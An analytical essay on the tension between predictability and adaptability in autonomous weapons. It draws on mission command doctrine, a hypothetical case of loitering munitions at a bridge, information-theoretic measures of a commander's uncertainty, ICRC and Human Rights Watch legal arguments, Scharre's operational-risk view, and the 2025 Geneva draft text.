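# Predictability versus Adaptability in Autonomous Weapons

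## Mission command and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armies want such weapons to be both predictable and adaptable, but the two qualities are hard to combine. Predictability matters because a commander who launches a weapon has to be able to say beforehand what it may strike, and weapons law, weapons testing and the duties of commanders all depend on that ability. Adaptability is a weapon's capacity to change what it does in response to conditions its commander did not know about or expect. Armies have long valued adaptability in soldiers. The US Army, like a number of others, trains junior leaders to depart from the plan when it no longer makes sense, and calls this way of commanding mission command. Arms control researchers, lawyers, engineers and military theorists disagree about how much of this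 latitude a machine should get.

### Mission command

Under mission command, the superior states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. The U.S. Army's current doctrine manual, *Mission Command* (2019), traces the idea to Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers came to think that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better if they could act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, believed no plan could be relied on past the first clash with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only essential orders and leave the tactics to the people on the spot. By 1888 the German drill regulations included this approach, called *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"). The U.S. Army's 1905 field regulations advised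 officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive or its author could not forecast the circumstances, and to "leave open the means to be employed". This is also reasonable advice for launching a drone that may lose its radio link.

Mission command is based on the idea that no plan covers every possibility, and that no one person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to make every important decision in a battle. The enemy may do something unexpected, or a road may be impassable. If units have to report each surprise to headquarters and wait for a new order, it is often too late to respond by the time the order arrives.

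The Army names seven principles that mission command depends on: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Competence comes from training, and commanders keep assessing it to decide how much freedom to give a subordinate. Trust grows out of shared experience, and the Army sees few shortcuts to it. Shared understanding means that people up and down the chain of command see the situation and the purpose of the operation in much the same way, even if they would solve the problem differently. The commander's intent briefly states the purpose of an operation and the desired result, to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Mission orders state the result to reach but not how to reach it. Disciplined initiative is action a subordinate takes without new orders, within the commander's intent, when the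 situation has changed. Risk acceptance means that commanders tolerate the possibility of a bad outcome, provided they have a reasonable amount of information about what may happen. The Army calls going ahead without that information gambling.

A commander's intent can be very short. *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, by US Navy captain Bill Shafley, cites the letter that Admiral Chester Nimitz wrote to his two subordinate admirals before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The letter was five sentences long and, in essence, told them to avoid attacking unless they knew they could win.

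Under mission command, subordinates have a duty to take initiative. They follow the plan until they see that it no longer suits the situation, and then they must act, even without being told to. Losing communications strengthens this duty. A subordinate with time and a working radio should report the new situation and recommend a course of action. One who cannot reach the commander must depart from orders that no longer fit, after weighing the gain against the risk of disrupting coordination in the wider operation. If in doubt, the subordinate should act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent. Commanders can delegate authority but remain fully responsible for what subordinates do with it. They must also judge how much to delegate. The Army expects tighter control over closely timed operations, such as air assaults, than over pursuits, and it tells commanders to weigh factors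 including training, trust, and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity.

Mission command gives the superior a subordinate who is predictable in purpose but not in method. The manual's example is the night of 9 July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy was nearby, cutting communication lines and blocking roads. A staff officer could have predicted that these men would try to form a buffer in front of the 7th Army's landing, but not which line a given group would cut. The unpredictability itself helped, because the defenders mistook each small attack for a large one, and the most exaggerated reports put the attackers at ten times their real number. The example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence that it works, because the story comes from a popular account of airborne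 legend and the Army chose it to flatter the doctrine.

Commanders have to work to ensure that subordinates will predictably pursue the intended purpose. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman describing what he wanted done against the Confederate army in Georgia, left the method to Sherman, and asked to see his plan. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman restated the purpose in his own words and added that he would therefore keep the enemy too busy to send troops against the other Union forces. Grant could see from the reply that Sherman understood his intent. Theorists dispute whether a commander can convey intent to a machine in a comparable way.

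### What an autonomous weapon does

The definition at the head of this section is close to the US Defense Department's. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states hold something like it. They report that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in Geneva where states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discuss autonomous weapons, agreed on much the same wording for lethal systems in 2026. Lundgren and Wood complain that the definition is very broad, covering decades-old missile interceptors and even landmines.

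The word "autonomous" is broad enough to include weapons with fixed behaviour. A landmine, for example, selects its target without a human but cannot adapt. The word covers three kinds of behaviour, which people often confuse.

Some weapons follow fixed rules. A mine goes off under enough weight, and the Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, flies out and attacks radar emitters. A commander may not know which radar a Harpy will hit, but the rule linking what the drone detects to what it does is simple.

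Other weapons use sensor data to choose among options. Software built before launch computes from camera images or other readings which route to fly, which object to treat as a target and when to strike. The V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, seems to be one of these weapons. It is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it and explodes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the V2U can operate where jamming rules out radio control and can use AI to find, select and attack targets by itself. The software's calculation can be too large for anyone to follow, and its output varies with the scene, but the software itself does not change during flight.

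In-field learning changes a weapon's own decision software during use, after the weapon has been approved. Most machine-learning software in weapons learns from data in a laboratory, and its developers then freeze it, so it does not change during use. A frozen image recogniser may make baffling mistakes, but it will make the same mistake whenever it gets the same image.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's 2022 definition of an autonomous weapon distinguishes a program's internal states, such as its current estimate of a tank's position, from its transition rules, which determine its next state and action from its current state and sensor readings. A weapon that only chooses actions from sensor data constantly changes its states but not its rules, whereas in-field learning changes the rules. Lundgren and Wood object to the definition partly on the ground that it would be illegal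 to deploy any weapon able to alter its own states and possibly its own programming. That seems right, or at least arguable, for programming, but it can't be right for states, because a guided missile alters an internal state when it updates its estimate of a target's position. The 2022 definition also treats the ability to change rules as optional. Lundgren and Wood's better point is that the basic definition should leave out in-field learning, which should be named as a separate feature when a weapon has it. Otherwise, a problem specific to learning weapons would be treated as a problem with all autonomous weapons.

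### The dilemma

Armies want weapons that can choose for themselves largely because of jamming, since a drone that needs its operator is useless once the enemy cuts the link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators picked the targets on their screens, but the drones had software that could adjust their flight after they lost the signal. In *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 2*, an essay for naval officers, Tim McGeehan argues that where links fail, mission command will be "the only option" for machines as well as people, because nobody can write complete instructions in advance.

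In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's target for first operating capability is October 2027. The Army has ordered its buyers to prioritise autonomous fires (artillery, rockets and missiles) for fielding by fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). One of its corps is to test an autonomous fires battery, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing*.

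It is less clear how far this goes towards weapons that pick their own targets. American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish, includes a warning that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". When asked about this, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* includes both statements.

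Letting a weapon adapt as a good subordinate does would make it harder to review, test and answer for, but a weapon that never adapted would be much less useful once its operators lost contact with it.

### Twelve munitions and a bridge

Suppose an armoured column is heading for a bridge, and a commander sends twelve loitering munitions to stop it. The commander's intent is simply that the column must not reach the bridge. Soon after launch, the enemy jams the link, and the commander can no longer redirect the munitions, recall them or see their camera feeds. As far as the commander knows, the column is equally likely to take any of four roads, one of which runs through a village.

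The commander had to decide before launch how much autonomy to give the munitions. A rough calculation shows how much this decision mattered, under the generous assumption that munitions always find a column on a road they are monitoring.

| Plan before launch | Chance of meeting the column | Munitions that meet it | Chance of an attack on the village road |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve watch one open road | 1 in 4 | 12 | None |
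| Four watch each of the three open roads | 3 in 4 | 4 | None |
| Three watch each of the four roads | Certain | 3 | 1 in 4 |
| All search the four roads and gather where the column is | Certain, if the search is quick enough | Up to 12 | 1 in 4 |

The first three plans need only fixed rules that tell each munition to fly to a given stretch of road and attack any armoured vehicle that enters it. A commander who keeps the munitions off the village road accepts a one-in-four chance that the column gets through, and can state that chance before launch. The last plan needs munitions that make choices from sensor data, and probably a way for them to signal one another through the jamming. It is closest to what a good lieutenant would do with twelve anti-tank teams and no radio. It also brings the most explosive power to the column wherever the column is, including between the houses.

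In-field learning would also let munitions change their own software during an attack. Suppose the enemy has put inflatable decoys on one road, and the first munition to arrive hits one. If the others then revised their test for telling a tank from a decoy, the last munition to strike would be running software that no one had examined, and the revised test might be better or much worse.

On one reading of the American rules, these munitions are not autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected, and the commander did select this column. Just Security discusses a similar case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that its aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear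 whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The bridge munitions raise much the same problem even if the column stays together, because they have to find it again, on a road the commander could not name, and identify it as the right one. No human takes part in that step, so it makes more sense to treat them as autonomous weapons.

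## What it means for a weapon to be predictable

A commander who lets the twelve munitions follow the column can be fairly sure they will attack armoured vehicles, but cannot know on which road. Whether that makes the munitions predictable depends on what the commander needs to know beforehand.

Predictability of behaviour is how well a person can foresee the weapon's actions, such as which road it will fly to. Predictability of effects is how well a person can foresee what the weapon may strike and what harm may follow, regardless of the actions that lead to them. Reliability is how consistently the weapon performs its task under stated conditions. Understandability is how well a person can grasp why the weapon does what it does. A weapon can have any one of these qualities without the other three.

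### Four weapons with one quality each

A weapon's behaviour can be predictable even when its effects are not. For example, a munition might have a known fault that makes it always turn left after two kilometres in fog and dive, for reasons its makers have never found. A commander who launches it in fog knows exactly what it will do, even though it will fail at its task every time. But if it comes down on a busy road, nobody can predict whom it will hit.

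Suppose a submarine fires a torpedo into a stretch of ocean where the only vessel is an enemy frigate. Opaque software steers the torpedo, its path changes with every echo, and it loses the frigate about half the time. The captain cannot say where it will go or whether it will hit. But it has nothing to hit except the frigate, so its effects are predictable.

A weapon can be reliable without being predictable in other ways. Suppose a drone sent over an enemy-held town destroys a tank on 99 flights out of 100. The commander still does not know which tank it will find, what route it will take, or whose house will be next to the tank, and nobody can follow the software's reasoning. A weapon can also be understandable without being reliable or having foreseeable effects. Anyone can understand that an old sea mine adrift from its mooring explodes when a hull presses on it, but nobody knows where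 the current will take it, which ship it will meet, or whether the fuse still works.

The debate on weapons has been slow to settle these distinctions. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the UN talks on such weapons, Wallach (2016) noted that engineers had traditionally judged weapons by reliability, and called for definitions of predictability and risk as well. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure can be predictable, as with the munition in the fog. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, likewise treat predictability as the degree to which a person can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", whether or not the outcome is correct.

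The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. It distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which the system carries out its task, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome. The narrow sense is close to understandability and the broad one to predictability of effects. When two governments both call for predictable weapons, one may therefore want a mechanism that its officers can understand, and the other an assurance about who could be harmed.

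### Why autonomous weapons surprise people

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from two common demands: that AI do what people expect, and that it do so for reasons they can understand. Its main example is a fully autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be exceptionally reliable and technically predictable, which means roughly that it performs in use as it did in testing. The people who send it in still cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what it will meet in the tunnels. Holland Michel calls this operational unpredictability and finds some of it in every autonomous system, even one that never fails and whose outcomes people can reasonably anticipate. In the terms used above, the drone's behaviour is unpredictable, but its effects may still be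 predictable because it only makes a map.

The drone's surroundings are only one cause of surprise. Another is software that turns inputs into outputs by a process nobody can see, the "black box" of the title. A third is hidden interactions between the parts of a weapon, or between weapons in a swarm. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's work, write that these can create feedback loops, and they think machine learning makes them more likely. At the bridge, one munition might mistake a tractor for a tank and signal the rest, and the group might then treat each new arrival as further evidence that the column was there.

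Data is a fourth cause. Armies find it hard to collect good data in war, and machine-learning software may meet conditions that its training data did not cover. On releasing a later study of this problem by Holland Michel, UNIDIR quoted the researcher calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong if it means that nobody can foresee anything about the failures. Spazian and colleagues themselves point out that, because all autonomous systems fail, people can anticipate harm without knowing when or how it will happen. A commander may be able to estimate that one munition in fifty will go astray without knowing which one, or where.

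Spazian and colleagues warn that backup systems add complexity and may weaken human oversight, because operators come to rely on the machine too much. They also conclude from Holland Michel's study that predictability and understandability can change and have no universal measure, since both depend on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system. If that is right, no test can establish how predictable a weapon is in general, because an experienced operator on open steppe and a new one in a city would rightly judge the same drone differently.

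### Does a commander need an explanation?

The demand for intelligible reasons has produced the field of explainable AI, which builds tools that show people why a system gave a particular output. The US Defense Department and the ICRC have both listed explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that commanders need explainability much less than this suggests.

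Nathan Wood, a philosopher, accepts Holland Michel's point about the tunnel drone but denies that it is troubling. Nobody can say exactly what a soldier will do in the tunnels either. Even the simplest computer program, with one fixed output for each input, is unpredictable in this sense, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will come. Wood's test is whether people can predict what the system will do given particular inputs. Many autonomous weapons in service pass this test and contain no AI that would need explaining. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on a radar's signal. The soldier who fires it has to know when it works and when it does not, but not how to repair it.

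For weapons with opaque software, Wood asks who would read an explanation of the weapon's behavior, and when. Engineers would benefit, because explanations help them train a system and find its faults. If nobody supervises the weapon during its mission, nobody can read an explanation then. An explanation given before launch would have to cover every angle of approach, temperature and kind of light that might affect the software, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. A human supervisor could read an explanation during the mission but would have little time. An explanation short enough for combat leaves out subtle factors, and a full one may require an engineer's training to understand.

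Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which heatmaps marked the parts of a dog photograph that an image recogniser relied on. The map for "Siberian husky" looked much like the map for "transverse flute", but a supervisor who saw only the first would probably have found it convincing. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, describes a similar weakness in surrogate models, which are simple, readable models that researchers fit to the outputs of a complex one. Surrogates only approximate the original, and some scholars call what they provide an "ersatz understanding".

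Wood would rather have handlers who know their systems well, as dog handlers do. Nobody can look into the mind of a combat dog, yet its handler can usually say what it will do and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can tell apart six ways the family dog, Buddy, sniffs. A faster sniff, for example, means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and is still looking for it, so Wood has to put him on the leash at once. A stranger with a written description of that sniff would not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general better than a handler does and still be worse at predicting that handler's dog. Wood also thinks that opacity matters less where there are few wrong targets to hit. The software that flew simulated dogfights in a US research programme is almost certainly opaque, but air combat between jet fighters offers few chances to hit the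 wrong target, so the setting does much to make the software's effects predictable.

Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, holds that users lose predictability if they do not understand a system well enough. His view is closer to Wood's than it looks, because Wood also wants users to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. Wood rejects only the idea that they need a reason for each decision.

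A more serious difficulty is that a handler's experience may not carry over to new conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate problems, and notes that small changes in the input to modern machine-learning models may produce chaotic changes in the output. A dog that behaves well in light rain will probably behave much the same in heavier rain, but an image recogniser might not. If engineers found that the recogniser identified tanks partly by the snow around them, they could warn a commander that the weapon might fail in spring before anyone had seen it do so. So explanations may matter to commanders indirectly, through the people who test the weapon.

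The comparison with dogs also assumes that the handler is near enough to step in. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that an opaque object recogniser's mistake does no harm by itself, because a person must decide what to do next. If the same recogniser is part of a weapon that attacks on its own, its mistake may lead to an attack that nobody foresaw. Once the enemy jams the link to the bridge munitions, the handler can no longer stop them, so knowing how they behave helps only in deciding whether to launch.

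Wood deliberately leaves out in-field learning, which would make the argument for handlers harder to apply. Munitions with the same frozen software are copies of one another, so experience with one carries over to the rest, an advantage dog handlers don't have. Learning would end that advantage. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines a lieutenant in Sana'a who orders an autonomous weapon to strike sniper nests, having used others of the same model for this without incident. This one had fought in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses of a certain kind. It fires on a similar house and kills ten civilians. Scherer concludes that soldiers would need both "type training" in how the model works and learns, and "unit familiarity", knowledge of what this particular machine has learned. Unit familiarity would be hard to get, since the machine collects a great deal of data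 in each battle and nobody may know which parts of it will matter in the next.

### Measuring the commander's uncertainty

Some arithmetic helps to separate what worries Holland Michel from what worries Wood. It is an illustration made up for the bridge example and comes from no study of weapons, though the formula is standard in information theory:

H(A|K) = I(A;S|K) + H(A|S,K)

K stands for everything the commander knows at launch, including how the munitions work. S stands for the local situation that their sensors will register, such as which road the column is on. A is the weapon's action, in this case the road the munitions fly to. H measures uncertainty in bits. Certainty is 0 bits, a fair coin toss is 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely roads is 2 bits. The upright bar means "given", so H(A|K) is the commander's uncertainty at launch about what the weapon will do. I(A;S|K)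 is the part of that uncertainty that would vanish if the commander learned the local situation, and H(A|S,K) is the part that would remain.

Suppose the munitions follow a deterministic rule, so the same sensor readings always lead to the same action, and the commander knows that rule. The last term is then zero, and the commander's uncertainty about the action equals the local information that the weapon uses. So a commander cannot know exactly what a weapon will do if it responds to facts the commander lacks.

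One plan for the bridge sends all twelve munitions to the main road, which avoids the village. Another has them find the column and follow it, whichever road it is on. As before, the column is equally likely to be on any of the four roads, and munitions on the right road always find it.

| | All go to the main road | All follow the column |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about where the munitions go | 0 bits | 2 bits |
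| Chance of catching the column | 25% | 100% |
| Uncertainty about whether they catch it | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |
| Chance that they strike in the village | 0% | 25% |
| Uncertainty about whether they strike there | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |

An event with a one-in-four chance has an uncertainty of ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits. This is less than the 1 bit of a coin toss because the event is easier to guess. The figure appears in both columns of the table only because the military column has a one-in-four chance of taking the main road and the same chance of taking the village road.

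A commander who fixes the munitions to the main road knows where they will go but not whether they will stop the column. If they are allowed to follow the column instead, they will catch it, but the commander can't know whether that will happen among houses. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability before performance. If that means predictable behaviour, the advice favours fixing the munitions to the main road, and the column gets through three times in four. If it means predictable effects, the 2 bits of uncertainty about roads matter much less than the 0.81 bits about the village. A rule that kept the munitions out of the village would remove the uncertainty about the village without fixing them to one road.

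Better information can also make a weapon more predictable. If a scout reports which road the column is taking just before launch, the munitions that follow the column become as predictable to their commander as the fixed ones, although their software has not changed. K has grown, and S no longer contains any surprises. This is one reason to agree with Holland Michel that predictability is partly a property of the person and the situation.

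Opaque software increases the last term, H(A|S,K), because a commander who does not know the rule cannot predict the action even after learning exactly what the camera will register. This is true of frozen software as well. Wood's test is whether people can predict a system's response to given inputs, which amounts to requiring that this term be small. The tunnel drone is unpredictable because the other term, I(A;S|K), stays large however well anyone knows the drone. Wood is right that the two terms deserve different treatment, because a weapon cannot adapt without the uncertainty in I(A;S|K), and opacity alone does not make a weapon more adaptable.

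Bits are a crude measure of uncertainty, however, because they don't reflect how serious each possible outcome would be. A weapon that is equally likely to hit either of two empty trucks leaves its commander with one bit of uncertainty, and so does a weapon that is equally likely to hit a tank or an ambulance.

### What the enemy can predict

A commander can predict the fixed munitions because they follow a simple rule, but an enemy can learn that rule too. The enemy may capture a munition and take it apart, or watch enough attacks to work it out. If the enemy learns that all twelve munitions go to the main road, it will send the column down another road, and the chance of catching the column falls from 25% to zero.

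*Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) describes an agent that must complete a task while revealing as little as possible about its path to an observer. The observer knows the task and works out each step with yes-or-no guesses. As the task gained restrictions, the observer needed fewer guesses on average. Real enemies know less than this observer, who knew exactly how the agent could move. Still, the result suggests that each limit a commander places on a weapon may also help the enemy. For example, an enemy who knew that the munitions never entered the village could drive the column through it.

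One defence is deliberate randomness. Suppose the munitions pick one of the four roads at random. The commander's uncertainty about where they will go is 2 bits, the same as for munitions that follow the column. But because the choice doesn't depend on the column's position, all of this uncertainty is in H(A|S,K) and none is in I(A;S|K). The munitions catch the column only 25% of the time. Randomness is still useful because it hides the plan, and the 25% holds whichever road the enemy picks, even if the enemy knows the choice is random. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) balances unpredictability against performance by looking for the agent whose movements are hardest to predict among those whose performance stays above a set minimum.

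A weapon can be predictable to its commander but not to the enemy. If staff draw the road by lot before launch and load the result, the commander has 0 bits of uncertainty and the enemy still has 2, because the commander's K includes the result and the enemy's does not. If the munitions drew the road in flight, after the jamming began, neither side would know it beforehand. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) describes training agents with a single setting whose sign determines whether their actions reveal or conceal their goals. If a weapon's movements revealed its purpose to friendly troops, they would also reveal it to any enemy who could see them, unless the friendly troops knew something the enemy did not.

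Adaptive weapons can be easier for the enemy to predict than for their own commander. The enemy knows which road its column is on, but the commander at the bridge does not. If the enemy knows that the munitions follow the column, it has 0 bits of uncertainty about where they will go, while the commander has 2. The enemy could also steer the munitions, for example by sending a few old armoured vehicles down one road as bait while the real column took another.

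## The case for prohibiting weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated

If an enemy can lure the bridge munitions down a road with a few old armoured vehicles, it can influence where they strike, and the commander may never have considered that road. Red Cross lawyers, human rights campaigners and many governments believe that international law already forbids launching a weapon if nobody can foresee what it may hit, and they want a new treaty to make this explicit. They base their case on long-standing rules on indiscriminate weapons, and the ban they propose would cover at least some weapons that adapt.

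### From indiscriminate weapons to unpredictable ones

The ICRC makes the fullest version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025. The paper starts from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Customary IHL, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Lawyers call such weapons indiscriminate by nature. A soldier can also make an indiscriminate attack with a lawful weapon, for instance by firing a rifle blindly into a town. Whether an attack is indiscriminate depends on its circumstances, but a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the circumstances in which armies would normally use it.

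These duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes certain precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC holds that nobody can hand over to a machine the judgement of whether an attack is lawful. With most weapons, a person picks a target and a moment, and can make that judgement shortly beforehand. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon usually doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. So activation is the last moment when a person is sure to be able to judge the strikes.

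The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, whatever might trigger it, over the whole area and time in which the weapon is active, and must allow for any changes they could reasonably foresee between activation and strike. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation, and cites a landmine treaty under which rules normally meant for attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

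Under this demanding standard, the commander at the bridge has to judge four possible attacks, because munitions that follow the column could attack on any of four roads. If an attack in the village would be unlawful because it would probably kill too many civilians for the military gain, the plan fails, even though the column will probably take another road. The plan passes if the commander programs the munitions to stay out of the village and finds that attacks on the other three roads would be lawful, even though nobody can predict on which of the three the attack will happen. The standard therefore leaves a weapon some freedom to adapt, provided a person has already judged every option open to it.

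Nobody can judge every option if there are too many, so the ICRC wants strict limits on where, for how long and against what these weapons operate. The kind of target matters because its legal status must not change between launch and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts a tank, which stays a military objective, with a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon hits it. People's status can change even faster, since a soldier may surrender or be wounded moments before a strike. The ICRC would ban all autonomous weapons that target people. These difficulties arise even if the weapon follows a fixed rule and never learns.

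The ICRC is most concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after an attack has begun, because the weapon may then use force in circumstances, or in a manner, that its user did not foresee. It also worries about complex swarms, whose members may together behave in ways that nobody programmed. The commander of such a swarm could at best work with probabilities. The ICRC finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of either kind of weapon. It likens using a weapon that people cannot understand, predict or explain to blind firing, and concludes that machine-learning weapons that change during an attack would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

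The argument's weakest step is to equate relying on probabilities with firing blindly. Artillery officers also rely on probabilities, because shells scatter around their aim point. Nobody calls a howitzer indiscriminate by nature for that reason, since gunners have measured the scatter and can map the area outside which a shell is very unlikely to land. Engineers might be able to do something similar for a swarm with frozen software. They could not do it for munitions that changed their own criteria for identifying tanks during flight, because the measurements would describe software the munitions were no longer running. The argument is therefore much stronger against in-field learning than against swarms.

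The ICRC's treatment of opaque software is open to a similar objection. The torpedo in the previous section, fired at a lone frigate, had opaque software but predictable effects. The ICRC could reply that a navy would also use the torpedo in busier seas, and that the ban on indiscriminate weapons concerns all the normal circumstances of use. This is a good answer if the navy plans to fire the torpedo into shipping lanes. If the navy's own rules confine it to areas without civilian ships, the absence of those ships is part of the normal circumstances, and the opacity matters much less.

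The ICRC wants a treaty against these weapons, even if they are already unlawful, because practice is changing. Armies have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who could intervene. They are now developing swarms and loitering munitions for a wider range of targets and places. The ICRC fears that without clear limits, states will gradually erode existing protections by reinterpreting them. It points out that states banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used, but fully banned anti-personnel mines only after trying weaker restrictions.

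The treaty it proposes would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits on their targets, area, duration and scale, and only where no civilians were present. They would also need human supervision and a way to switch them off or, where necessary, make them destroy or disable themselves. The bridge munitions lose their link soon after launch, so a built-in timer would be about the only such safeguard they could have.

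Human Rights Watch takes much the same view. In its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), delivered in Geneva on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep a rule that only a human may change a weapon's target and mission parameters, along with provisions to make autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These requirements apply to the machine as well as its effects, and they would rule out some weapons that the ICRC's test of possible strikes might allow.

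### Harm before anyone can step in

A commander may care about unpredictability for reasons unrelated to law. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets the legal questions aside. He assumes that an autonomous weapon normally works and that armies can sometimes use it lawfully, and asks what happens when it fails.

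Scharre thinks that to control an unsupervised machine, people must be able to predict how it will behave in a given setting, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does. A family can leave a thermostat running while they are away and find out whether it worked when they come home, because a faulty thermostat can't do much damage. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a machine could do before anyone corrects it. It depends on how dangerous the task and the setting are, and on how long the failure lasts.

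Scharre thinks autonomous weapons carry a different kind of risk from weapons that need a person's approval before each attack. If a weapon that needs approval starts picking the wrong targets, its operator can refuse the next one. An autonomous weapon could, in the worst case, keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, possibly over a wide area.

Other weapons of the same type may share the fault, and a hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose twelve soldiers see a convoy of farm tractors at dusk, and each has a 2% chance of mistaking a tractor for a tank, independently of the others. There is a 22% chance that at least one will fire, but less than a 0.2% chance that three or more will. Now suppose twelve munitions run identical software that mistakes tractors for tanks in a certain light, and that this light occurs on 2% of missions. The average number of wrong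 strikes per mission is 0.24 in both cases, but with the munitions, all twelve attack the tractors on 2% of missions.

The uniformity that helps handlers also lets an enemy who discovers a fault exploit it in every copy. Scharre worries most about mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side at once because of hacking, enemy manipulation, software errors or unexpected interactions with their surroundings. Testing and training reduce the danger, but Scharre argues that complex systems whose parts interact quickly will eventually have accidents.

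Scharre wrote in a paper ten years ago that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", which is no longer true, and that machines cannot adapt to new situations as people can, which is less true now. More flexible software may fail less often, but it does not shorten a failure if nobody can reach the weapon, so the argument about damage potential still holds.

The argument doesn't lead to a ban, however, and Scharre does not ask for one. He tells armies to weigh the risk against the military benefit and to combine people and machines wherever they can. Armies can also reduce the damage a weapon could do without making it any more predictable. Each munition at the bridge explodes once, so twelve of them can make at most twelve wrong strikes, however badly their software fails. This is a good reason to limit how many attacks an autonomous weapon may make and how long it may fly, whatever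 one thinks of the legal argument.

### The Geneva draft

In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 trying to put such limits into words that all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could accept. The Convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a text. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, would prohibit states from using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) if their "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of use. This follows the ICRC's argument, since the prohibition depends on a weapon's effects in a particular use and not on the type of machine.

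Another clause, on adaptation, stated that states should ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. States should also limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, so that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects. These clauses were worded with "should", whereas the ban on unforeseeable effects was a flat prohibition.

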